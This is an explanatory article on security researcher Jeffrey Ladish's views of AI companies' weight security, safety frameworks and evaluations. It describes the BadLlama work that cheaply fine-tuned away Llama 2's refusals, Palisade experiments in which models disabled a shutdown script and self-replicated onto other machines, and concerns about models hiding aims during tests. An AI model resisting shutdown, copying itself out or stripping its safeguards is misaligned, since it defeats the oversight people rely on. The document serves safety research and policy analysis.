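# Jeffrey Ladish on the safety practices and commitments of leading AI companies

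## Who Jeffrey Ladish is and what he is judging

Jeffrey Ladish is a computer security specialist who directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems can hack and how far people can keep control of them. Until 2022 he worked on security at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Since then he has publicly assessed the companies that build the most capable AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. He has asked whether they can protect their models from theft, how much their safety rules and tests prove, and whether competition lets them keep promises that cost money.

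### From Anthropic to Palisade

Ladish did his Anthropic work through Gordian, his own security consulting firm, according to SCAI's *Jeffrey Ladish* (2025), a biography on the website of a Singapore conference on AI. He has also helped other technology companies and philanthropic organisations set up secure systems, and has advised the White House and the US Department of Defense. Earlier, he spent a year or two on biosecurity policy at Stanford, he told Daniel Filan in the April 2024 interview *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*. That background is relevant because AI companies now test their models for several main risks, including whether they can help with biological weapons.

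In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish recalled that he and Ben Mann were the only members of Anthropic's security team in 2022, and that both were part-time. He spent some of his time finding more people to work in the field. By the time of the talk, the team had a few dozen members under Jason Clinton, who had come from Google, and Anthropic planned to double it soon.

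So the company Ladish knew from the inside was very different from the one he was judging two years later. When he published the talk, about five months after giving it, he added a note acknowledging that he had left in 2022, that his comments on Anthropic reflected his "outside understanding at the time", and that they left out recent developments in its security policy. He can describe Anthropic in 2022 from firsthand experience, but his claims about it after that are a well-placed outsider's estimates. He seems to have been an outsider to OpenAI, Google and Meta throughout, since the only AI company his biographies say he has worked for is Anthropic.

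Ladish has other sources of information about the companies, including friends who work at them. In Cognitive Revolution's *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios*, the transcript of a February 2025 interview, he described friends in safety jobs at the companies who told him they were scared of what they were helping to build. This is useful to know, but he gave no names, and friends of Palisade's director are probably more worried than the average employee. He also talked at length with the people at RAND, an American research organisation, who were writing a large report on protecting AI models from theft. He said these conversations had influenced his thinking a lot, so where he and RAND agree, that should not count as two independent opinions.

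The rest of what he knows first-hand comes from Palisade's experiments on the models themselves. In one, reasoning models switched off a script that was meant to shut them down, in some cases after explicit instructions not to. Palisade Research's fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, referred to that result in a *New York Times* article. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* reported in May 2026 that, in another experiment, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into computers, copied themselves across and attacked further machines from there. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, objected that the test environments were "like soft jelly" and that the results might look much less scary on a real company network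 with even moderate monitoring. The experiments are therefore limited evidence about the companies' safety practices, since they show what a model can do in a laboratory and not how OpenAI or Google guards its own network.

### Model weights and why they are worth stealing

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network predicts text well and performs the tasks its developer cares about. Anyone who copies the weights can run the trained model on sufficiently powerful hardware without paying to train it. In the 2025 interview on Cognitive Revolution, Ladish said that one could walk out of the building with all of o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, on a hard drive in one's pocket.

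Customers use a model through the company's servers, where the company can block requests and close accounts. Someone who steals the weights avoids those controls and can also change the model. Ladish has tested this last possibility.

In 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a model whose weights people could download. Meta had put a lot of effort into *safety training*, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and Ladish thought it had done a decent job. He and three colleagues then set out to undo that training. He told Filan that they took a model whose refusals somebody had already broken, used it to generate a large set of forbidden questions with answers, and trained Llama 2 on those examples. This cost a couple of hundred dollars for the version with 13 billion weights. LoRA, a cheaper technique that adjusts far fewer numbers, did the same for the 70-billion version at a similar price.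 The result, which the team called BadLlama, still followed instructions and now answered questions about hacking, harassment and dangerous materials.

According to Ladish, safety training is so easy to remove because it leaves in place the harmful knowledge a model picks up from the internet in the first stage of training, and only teaches the model to withhold it in certain situations. A few counterexamples are enough to bring it back. Filan objected that if refusal is such a thin layer, it should also be easy to add. Ladish replied that the layer may be thin but has to cover a very large surface. A model that refuses a question in English may answer it in Swahili, because nobody trained it to refuse in Swahili. He admitted that he couldn't explain the mechanism well. Still, the finding that safety training is easy to remove looks solid, since Filan had seen at least three papers from October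 2023 that did much the same thing.

BadLlama was not very dangerous. Ladish said that Llama 2 was "just not that smart", and he agreed with Filan that one should compare such a model with what people can already find on Google. The experiment matters because the same method would release more harmful abilities in stronger models. If an attacker can strip out the safeguards for a few hundred dollars, the care a company took in training its model gives no protection once the weights are stolen. Ladish added that somebody who steals a model is probably under pressure to catch up, and so is unlikely to run it as cautiously as its developer planned to.

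No one needs to steal the weights of an *open-weight model*, because anyone may download them. Meta gave the weights of Llama 1, the predecessor of Llama 2, only to researchers who asked for them, but within a couple of weeks someone had posted them publicly online.

### How a safety framework works

A *safety framework* is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it looks for in its models and what protections each one requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first version that September. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, when METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Frameworks were voluntary at first. Since Ladish gave his talk, a California law, SB 53, has begun requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

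The frameworks differ in detail but most follow the same four steps, and OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons are a good illustration.

1. The company names a dangerous capability. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold at a model that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
2. It tests for that capability. The tests have to draw out the most the model can do, because a half-hearted test would make a dangerous model look safe.
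3. It sets the protections the capability requires. At "High", OpenAI requires safeguards before release and security controls during development. At the next threshold, "Critical", it requires the safeguards themselves during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.
4. It states what happens if the protections are missing. OpenAI's rule is that it does not release a "High" model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Meta's rule for its own top threshold is that it will stop development if it cannot reduce the risk.

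The frameworks of the four companies, as METR described them in December 2025, were these:

| Company | Framework | Name for its thresholds | Dangers it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), version 2.2 | Capability Thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | High, Critical | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
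| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Critical Capability Levels | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Moderate, high and critical risk | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons |

All four companies had conditions for halting both release and development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause.

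In the fourth step, someone has to decide whether a model has crossed the line, and under these frameworks that is normally the company. The question arose in July 2026, after OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought that on a plain reading of OpenAI's rules the models had reached "Critical". OpenAI did not respond when asked whether they had, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

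### AI Safety Levels, Security Levels and system cards

During his 2024 talk, Ladish asked who had heard of AI Safety Levels, and nearly everyone raised a hand. Far fewer had heard of Security Levels. The names are easy to mix up, but the two scales measure different things.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs) link how dangerous a model could be to the protections it needs. RAND's *Security Levels* (SLs) measure how capable an attacker an organisation can keep out. An organisation at SL1 can cope with random attacks by individuals, and one at SL2 can cope with most opportunistic crime, such as ransomware. SL3 is enough against well-resourced criminals. SL4 is enough against most *state actors* (government hacking or spying operations), as long as the most capable ones have other priorities. SL5 keeps out even the most capable ones when getting in is a priority for them. In 2024 Ladish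 guessed that most AI companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3.

If a model can significantly help somebody with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical weapon, Anthropic's rules require ASL-3 protections, which include filters on what users can get out of the model and controls against theft. A company is at SL3 if its network would stop a gang like Lapsus$, the hackers who stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft in 2022, but not a foreign intelligence service. The two levels are unrelated. If the company were only at SL1, the same model would be just as dangerous and would still require ASL-3 protections.

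Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, uses both scales. Anthropic no longer organises its recommendations around ASLs, but it still calls a set of existing safeguards "ASL-3 protections". It recommends that the whole industry have security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace rare experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons.

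Outsiders learn the results of a company's tests mostly from the *system card*, a report the company publishes with a new model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, cited the Claude 4 card in answering a critic. He wrote that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before release against two thresholds for ASL-4, one for weapons and one for automated AI research, and found that it had reached neither. The card describes those evaluations, so readers can check the company's reasoning to some extent, but the company chooses what to include.

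### His main statements and their dates

AI companies change their rules and their staff quickly, so each of Ladish's judgments needs a date. His most detailed judgments of company practice are from 2024 and early 2025.

- **February 2024, published around July 2024.** Ladish's talk at EA Global: Bay Area, a conference of the effective altruism movement. This is his fullest case on the theft of model weights, including why he thinks companies will not solve the problem without government.
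- **30 April 2024.** The interview with Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. It covers the Llama experiments, computer security at AI companies and *red lines*, the points at which development would have to stop or change.
- **27 February 2025.** An interview with Gus Docker, which appeared as the Future of Life Institute's *Why AIs Misbehave and How We Could Lose Control* (2025). Ladish returned to the companies' security and talked about the competition between them, but most of the conversation is about losing control of AI systems.
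- **May 2026.** A comment to the *Guardian* on Palisade's self-replication study, which Futurism also quoted. Ladish warned that it might soon be impossible to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy its own weights to thousands of computers. He was talking about what models can do, and did not assess any company's safeguards.

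## How well the companies protect their models from theft

In February 2024 Ladish put most AI companies somewhere between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's five-level scale, and argued that they would eventually need SL5. He was working from a ten-page interim report. A few months later RAND (2024) published the full version, *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing more than thirty experts, 14 of them senior staff at AI companies. It defines each level by the attackers a system can probably stop, and lists the minimum measures each level requires.

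| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Some of the measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets or make a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff devices; security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard; a programme against insider threats; two independent layers of defence |
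| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage for the weights; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

Ladish's example of the attackers SL3 should stop is Lapsus$, which he described, with only a little exaggeration, as a group of teenagers. In 2022 it broke into Nvidia and took source code, information about graphics cards and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords. It also broke into Microsoft and Okta, which manages logins for other businesses. The group used no advanced hacking tools. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI companies depend on, and its breach shows that even an important technology company doesn't automatically reach SL3.

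RAND's SL4 is meant to stop the kind of operation that a top cyber power can run more than 100 times a year. Ladish said SL4 might be enough for a company that China is trying to hack but that is number 400 on its list of targets.

### Where Ladish put the companies in 2024

Ladish called his estimate an informed guess based on talking to people, and thought the companies might differ quite a bit. In April he told Filan that he thought Anthropic would reach SL3 that year, citing the growth of its security team. He added that the higher levels are very difficult to reach and that the companies weren't lazy.

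Ladish considered Google significantly ahead of most companies because it had long thought about how to defend itself against states. But he did not give Google a level of its own, and he was talking about its security engineers in general, so it is unclear how much safer he thought Gemini's weights were than those of Claude or GPT-4.

RAND's findings fit his estimate fairly well. RAND said that working out which level a real system meets is challenging and even controversial, but it listed urgent measures that the companies had not fully put in place by mid-2024. One was to gather all copies of the weights onto a small number of monitored systems, which RAND treats as a critical part of SL2. Another was a programme against insider threats, which belongs to SL3. A company that lacked these was not at SL3, although RAND did not say which measures each company lacked.

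A more alarming press report appeared the same year. The Washington Times (2024) reported that investigators had found minimal security measures at AI labs, and that the consultancy Gladstone AI had learned of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. The report is less useful because its accounts are second-hand and the labs are unnamed, so it gives little evidence of whether OpenAI, for example, was nearer to SL2 or SL3.

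Filan also asked how much of the gap the companies could close with existing best practices. Ladish warned that his answer was a pretty wild guess. An ordinary company's security staff might know enough to close 20% of it. Google's best security people might close 70%, and the rest would take new research. He thought people know how to do this kind of research, which is why he called theft one of the more tractable problems in AI safety. RAND broadly agrees. It excluded from SL5 any measure that depends on novel research or might prove infeasible, but still concluded that SL5 is "currently not possible" because organisations have yet to develop several of the measures, which could take about five years.

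### Why he thought they would need SL5

Ladish expects the most capable states to make the top AI companies priority targets. He thinks these states can break into almost anything, but have to choose their targets because break-ins are expensive. Model weights are an attractive choice because a thief can use them straight away and mostly needs computers to run them on. By contrast, the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, and Chinese hackers stole many of the plans, but China still had to learn how to manufacture an aircraft.

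Ladish also cites the F-35 as evidence that wanting to protect something isn't enough, since the American government had every reason to guard it. He could not name an organisation that was clearly at SL5, even among defence companies and intelligence agencies.

Anthropic now accepts part of this. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes weights as valuable targets for attackers "including well-resourced state actors". The disagreement is about when a company must be able to stop them. Anthropic's 2025 rules left out state hackers who target the company specifically, on the grounds that its models at that stage would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. That seems reasonable for weapons, because a government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model whose main danger is that it can help a science graduate.

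But Ladish was also worried about thieves who would use a stolen model to build a stronger one. His example was OpenAI's 2023 "superalignment" plan, which relied on AI systems about as capable as human researchers to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. The same systems could also do research on making AI more powerful. OpenAI might restrict them to safety work and watch them closely, but a thief in a hurry to catch up might do neither. This is a guess about how a thief would behave, though one such thief would be enough to cause the problem.

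Experts do not agree that SL5 is the right target. Some of the people RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operations. If the first group is right, Ladish is asking for far too much. If the second is right, even SL5 won't protect against those operations. The interviewees agreed much more about SL1 and SL2.

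### Weights or source code

Ladish thinks that source code, including the programs a company uses to train its models, is probably even more important to protect than the weights. A thief who has the weights can run and alter the current model, but one who also has the code can start training a better one. He imagined a company that has an extremely powerful model and holds off on building the next one until it knows how to make it safe. Holding off would gain the company much less time if somebody else had the code.

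Code is also easier to steal than weights. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a company can physically limit how much data leaves its data centre and make copying them very slow. (RAND includes such limits in SL4, though its experts disagreed about whether they work and how much they would interfere with legitimate use.) Code is far smaller, and many more employees need to read and edit it.

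Filan objected that someone who steals only the code still needs a huge amount of computing power to train a model, whereas the weights are already trained. RAND gave a similar reason for concentrating on weights: they combine the results of all the computing power, data and know-how that went into a model, and GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

Ladish noted that OpenAI's rivals took a long time to match GPT-4, even though they seemed to have enough computing power, because building a model that good takes so much engineering. So the know-how is scarce and worth stealing, but a thief would also need good engineers to use it. Source code is therefore most dangerous in the hands of a state or company that already has large data centres and a strong team, while other thieves would gain more from the weights.

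Later work supports Ladish's view that code is hard to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. These exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and the report calls them "far harder to contain" than weights. They are also valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But the report does not rank them above weights. Its support for Ladish is also not fully independent, because Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, was one of the people whose conversations had shaped Ladish's thinking.

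### A company may not know it has been hacked

Ladish's only note for his interview with Filan was "security epistemology". When he worked on Anthropic's security, he kept adding protections but had no good way to find out whether they worked. An engineer can measure how often a website goes down, but a security team that has seen no intrusions may have excellent defences, may not have been attacked yet, or may have missed a break-in.

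Ladish had some evidence that undetected intrusions are common. Leaked records from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, list many targets whose compromise never became public. National security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. So a company's statement that it knows of no theft is weak evidence that no state has its weights. Ladish thought only people with a state's hacking skills could properly test a company's defences, which is one reason he wanted government help.

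Some of Ladish's own claims are hard to check for the same reason. In his talk, he said he expected that states had already stolen weights or other crucial intellectual property from AI companies. He gave no example, but if the best intrusions go undetected, the lack of a known case doesn't prove him wrong. RAND knew of only one or two leading models that had leaked permanently, Meta's first Llama and a model from the French company Mistral. Neither is known to have been stolen by a state.

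Ladish felt he understood ransomware gangs, who announce themselves to their victims, but he said he had "never been a state actor" and was frustrated to know so little about what states can do. His estimate that the companies were between SL2 and SL3 is more reliable than what he said about SL4 and SL5, because the lower levels mostly concern criminals.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and the forecast

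Ladish predicted that Anthropic would reach SL3 in 2024. The nearest public evidence came in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 that month under its ASL-3 deployment and security standards. Until then, its rules had required only the ASL-2 security standard, which resembles SL2 because it requires systems to stop most opportunistic attackers. Anthropic may well have exceeded this minimum, but even on a generous reading the forecast was several months early.

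It may also not have come true in May 2025, because ASL-3 security is not the same as SL3. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May, says the company must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted attacks. Anthropic expected this protection to take roughly 5–10% of its staff. These requirements are close to RAND's SL3, and the policy cites RAND's report as guidance. But a footnote excludes "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3.

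That footnote became the centre of a dispute in November 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a company's weights are no safer than the data centres that hold them. Claude runs on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and Habryka doubted that it could withstand one at a cloud provider if the provider's executives backed the theft.

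Jason Clinton, of Anthropic's security team, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud, and has made no exceptions. He later pointed to the May update, which excludes sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that the scenario was out of scope for the same reason.

Habryka and Karnofsky then argued about who counts as an insider. Habryka, like the people he had asked, took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, which would limit the exception to perhaps 50 to 100 people. If it included everyone at the cloud providers who can get at the machines, he thought the number would be 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky had in mind people with authorised access to the weights, and he did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had it. He said he wasn't sure why the footnote refers to access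 to systems instead of weights, and that he would push for a clearer version. His impression was that Anthropic met the standard, though he said the decision was not his.

Habryka seems to be right about the wording, since few readers would guess that an executive at Google might be one of Anthropic's insiders. That does not show the weights were actually at risk. Habryka himself estimated only about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year, and he thought it reasonable for Anthropic not to defend against this, provided it said so plainly. Clinton could not discuss particular partners, so outsiders had no way to check the controls at the data centres. Even a careful critic like Habryka, with the policy in front of him and two Anthropic employees answering his questions, could not settle whether the company met its own standard, so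 it is hard to see how any outsider could place it exactly on RAND's scale.

### What the companies have promised since

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. In 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security from about SL2 to about SL4, with the highest level for models that could carry out AI research with almost no human involvement. These recommendations do not show which level Google had reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" security standard that lists sensible practices but doesn't specify which attackers they should keep out, so it can't easily be compared with RAND's levels. Theft is not a concern for the models whose weights Meta gives away.

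Anthropic's 2025 policy went furthest, requiring security that protected a model's weights from "state-level adversaries", and perhaps something stronger, if the model could dramatically speed up AI development. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, replaced such requirements with industry-wide recommendations and a public roadmap of the company's own goals. None of the three companies had promised SL5.

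The roadmap gives the best public view of how much security work one of these companies has left. Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also thinks its AI could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. On Anthropic's own timeline, then, the models Ladish most wanted to protect could arrive some months before the company finishes hardening its systems. It hopes to remain highly protected against most attackers, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future ones.

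Anthropic has begun to test what SL5, the top of RAND's scale, would involve. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small prototype of the company's main workflows under "extreme security practices", including isolated networks. In May 2026 the company doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built the prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had mostly tested how much the restrictions slow people down, and had not focused on the accompanying physical security. The work is useful but far from SL5, which requires both isolation and physical security.

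Ladish told Filan in 2024 that many defences against spies would also help to stop a model from copying itself out of the company, such as splitting up permissions so that no single person or system can reach everything, and watching the logs for anything odd. Under a similar goal in the roadmap, Anthropic wants by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Ladish's remaining worry was persuasion. He thought a company could probably contain a model somewhat better at hacking than any human by cutting it off from outside networks, but he knew of nobody working on how to protect staff from a model that could talk several of them into helping it.

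## What safety rules, tests and disclosures can show

Good security makes a model harder to steal. Safety frameworks are supposed to define when a company should stop building stronger ones. Ladish told Filan in April 2024 that the people working on AI Safety Levels had taken something "not at all legible" and made it much easier to discuss. He thought evaluations and responsible scaling policies were a step in the right direction, but that the red lines had to be much clearer and that people should be working them out "like, yesterday".

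He also objected that the rules were optional. He summed up the governance of AI at the time as keeping an eye on it and forbidding crimes. He wanted the government to set a point after which developers must do things differently. California's SB 53 has since met part of that demand, but each developer still writes the framework it must comply with, so it largely decides where that point is.

### Where Ladish would draw a red line

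Ladish gave one example of a line that nobody should cross. He said a company has "gone too far" if it can use its AI systems as researchers to build a successor more than twice as good without human help, because its systems could then improve extremely quickly. He wanted developers to stop before that point, make sure they could secure their systems, and have a plan for continuing safely.

The example is clearly past the limit, so the place to stop is somewhere before it, though Ladish said he didn't know exactly where. He suggested putting the best experts in a room to work it out and publish arguments that outsiders could follow. He wanted the group to include Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of an AI catastrophe are wrong and whom Ladish said he doesn't like. Ladish would have argued that developers had already reached the point where they should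 do things very differently, but he accepted that people could reasonably disagree.

His example would need more work before a government could enforce it. It is unclear what a model has to be twice as good at. And if an AI did nearly all the research while one engineer approved the experiments, the company would not have crossed the line, although the danger would be much the same.

Measuring how close a model is to such a line has also proved hard. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines how Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Anthropic argued that the model could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. But Anthropic's models scored so high on most of its autonomy tests that the tests no longer showed the limits of their abilities, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its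 staff.

Those 16 people probably knew better than any outsider what the model could do in their jobs. But they are a small group, they work for the company whose plans depend on the answer, and nobody outside it can repeat the survey. The survey falls far short of the clear red line Ladish asked for.

### The comparison with a nuclear weapons project

Ladish told Filan he thought that if the government shared his beliefs, it would make every leading developer work in a very secure environment, report closely on what it was doing, and operate more like a nuclear weapons project than a technology company. He thought *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might be ten years away or only two. Even a 10% chance that it was two years away, he said, would more than justify drastic action to avoid stumbling into systems that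 nobody can control.

This argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on AGI being likely soon. Ladish's range of dates also looks reasonable today, since Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The argument still depends on two claims, that careless development would probably end in a loss of control and that government supervision would help prevent it. Ladish said much more about the danger than about how well supervision would work.

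The comparison with weapons projects also fits awkwardly with Ladish's hope that far more people, including people who work on farms, would understand AI development well enough to have a say in it. Weapons projects are secretive, and companies could report everything to the government while the public still knew very little.

Ladish did not think every dangerous ability called for such measures. He thought society might withstand many narrower threats, although he wanted close monitoring of biological ones. He was much more worried about general intelligence and the ability to do scientific research, where he thought there were points of no return.

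### Testing how well developers understand a model

Most safety tests measure what a model can do or how it behaves. Ladish also wanted companies to test how well they understand the model, because a model can behave well and still have hidden aims. If a model has aims its developer did not intend and can detect that it is being tested, behaving well until the test ends may be the best way to achieve them. A test that checks only for good behaviour cannot distinguish this model from a safe one.

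In 2024 this worry was mostly theoretical, but by 2026 it applied to the tests of a real product. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly with its assessment of the model's alignment. METR thought that *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, and suspected there were others not yet found. These concerns make the model's good results less reassuring, though they don't show that Opus 4.6 had hidden aims.

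Ladish credited the Anthropic researcher Hubinger with proposing tests of understanding as an important direction. These tests depend on *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers in this field told Ladish that their tools were not yet good enough for them even to specify what it would mean to understand a system. When he asked whether they understood the current systems, they said definitely not.

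Ladish thought they must have some basis for being so confident. He asked them to turn that basis into "a really bad metric", meaning a few questions that anyone who understood the model could answer. A company that couldn't answer them would know that it didn't understand its model. Correct answers wouldn't prove very much, but researchers would have a first test to improve on.

This is a sensible reply to people who say the science isn't ready. It also helps explain why a company might be reluctant to adopt such a test as a rule. If the researchers were right, every leading model of 2024 would have failed, and a company that required a pass before release could not have sold its leading model.

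Filan asked whether causal scrubbing, a method from the nonprofit Redwood Research, already did this. As he described it, a researcher tests the claim that one part of a network is responsible for a task by seeing how well the network does the task with that part more or less deleted. Filan acknowledged that this doesn't show what the part is doing. Ladish said he didn't know the method well enough to judge it, but he could imagine such a tool appearing to work while the model was still scheming. He expected interpretability tools to catch some bad behaviour long before anyone could fully explain a model. He would welcome that, as long as people remembered that they didn't know how much the tools were missing.

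Tests of ability can mislead too. Ladish noted that they measure a model together with its *scaffolding*, the software that gives it tools and keeps it on track. In one early Palisade experiment, an AI system hired a worker through Taskrabbit, a website for odd jobs, to fill balloons and bring them to an address. It hired another to deliver greeting cards that said "congratulations". The system relied partly on a browser extension that let GPT-4 click on things and fill in forms. Someone who had only chatted with GPT-4 might not have guessed it could help do this.

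Ladish expected later models to do such tasks with much less scaffolding. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers built poor tools, and customers may later build better ones.

### What Meta's tests missed

With Llama 2, Meta's tests seem to have been accurate, but they missed the easiest way to misuse the model.

Ladish thought the leak of Meta's Llama 1 was predictable, because if a company gives thousands of researchers access to a model's weights, one of them will probably leak the weights. He thought Meta probably knew this. Llama 1 had no safety training. According to a U.S. Senate letter of June 2023, ChatGPT refused to write a message in which someone's son asks for money to get out of trouble, while Llama wrote it.

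Meta took much more care with the next model. Its paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes three stages of safety training:

1. Meta collected prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, paired them with safe answers, and trained the model on the pairs.
2. It trained a separate model to score answers for safety, and used the scores to train Llama 2 further.
3. It had the model write answers after an instruction to be "a safe and responsible assistant", then trained it to give those safer answers without the instruction.

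*BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta hired more than 350 people for the first stage alone of its safety work on Llama 2. When human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 hostile prompts, Llama 2 broke the safety rules significantly less often than ChatGPT and several open-weight models. Ladish called this safety work "pretty decent".

Ladish and his colleagues reported their Llama 2 experiments in two papers. *BadLlama* covers the 13-billion-parameter version, and *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) covers the largest one. Both teams counted how many harmful requests the model refused before and after they removed its safety training.

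| Paper | Model | Harmful requests | Refused before | Refused after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 520 | 99% | 2% | Under $200 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 783 | 744 (95%) | 5 (0.6%) | Under $200 |

For comparison, Gade and colleagues estimated that the computing power to train the smaller model had cost Meta about $553,000.

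The team got the 2% figure by searching the replies for stock phrases such as "I cannot", a crude method that would have counted a useless reply without one of these phrases as compliance. The team also found the 520 requests repetitive and thought they left out many kinds of misuse, so it wrote a second test with 783 requests. This time three contractors read the replies without knowing which model had written them. The altered model followed 99.5% of the requests in most categories, and 90% of those for hate speech. Another evaluator rated its replies as moderately to very helpful on average. But a contractor who finds instructions for making a weapon helpful may not be able to tell whether they would work.

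The models also kept their general abilities. The larger one scored 63% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 62% before. The smaller one did slightly worse on most of eight standard tests.

Removing safety training has since become even cheaper. The follow-up *Badllama 3* (2024) puts the cost at under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The drop is smaller than it looks, because this figure covers only computing time, while the earlier $200 also paid for producing the training examples. The drop makes little practical difference, since almost anyone could already afford $200.

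Meta's tests showed how Llama 2 behaved as released, but not how it would behave after someone altered it. Lermen and colleagues noted that Meta's paper describes its safety work in detail but does not discuss this threat. They strongly recommended that developers assess the threat before releasing weights, since a company cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

Because the training was so easy to remove, Ladish also doubted that training of this kind, added at the end, would be enough to align an AGI. The experiments support this only weakly. They show that someone can deliberately remove a model's refusals cheaply, but not that a model would abandon its training when nobody has tampered with it.

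### Zuckerberg's reply

Palisade's work came up in the US Senate before the papers were published. On 13 September 2023, senators held a closed forum on AI with the heads of the largest technology companies. In his prepared opening statement, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), Meta's chief executive agreed that Congress should engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards.

Tristan Harris, who leads the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, then challenged Zuckerberg about Llama 2. According to Gizmodo's *The Usual Suspects of Big Tech Claim AI Will Kill Us All*, Harris said his centre had got the model to give instructions for making dangerous biological compounds. Zuckerberg reportedly replied that this information was already on the internet. Ladish told Filan that Harris had been talking about Palisade's work.

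Ladish accepted Zuckerberg's point, telling Filan, "Yep, that's true, but can we talk about future systems?" He thought people focused too much on what current models could do, and that the real task was to decide where the limits should be before models reached them.

Zuckerberg had the stronger argument about Llama 2. Neither of the 2023 papers compared the altered models with a search engine, though Ladish himself thought such research should. He also thought that bioterrorism is rare mainly because few capable people want to kill large numbers of others. He worried that later models, perhaps combined with other tools, might make ten times as many people capable of it.

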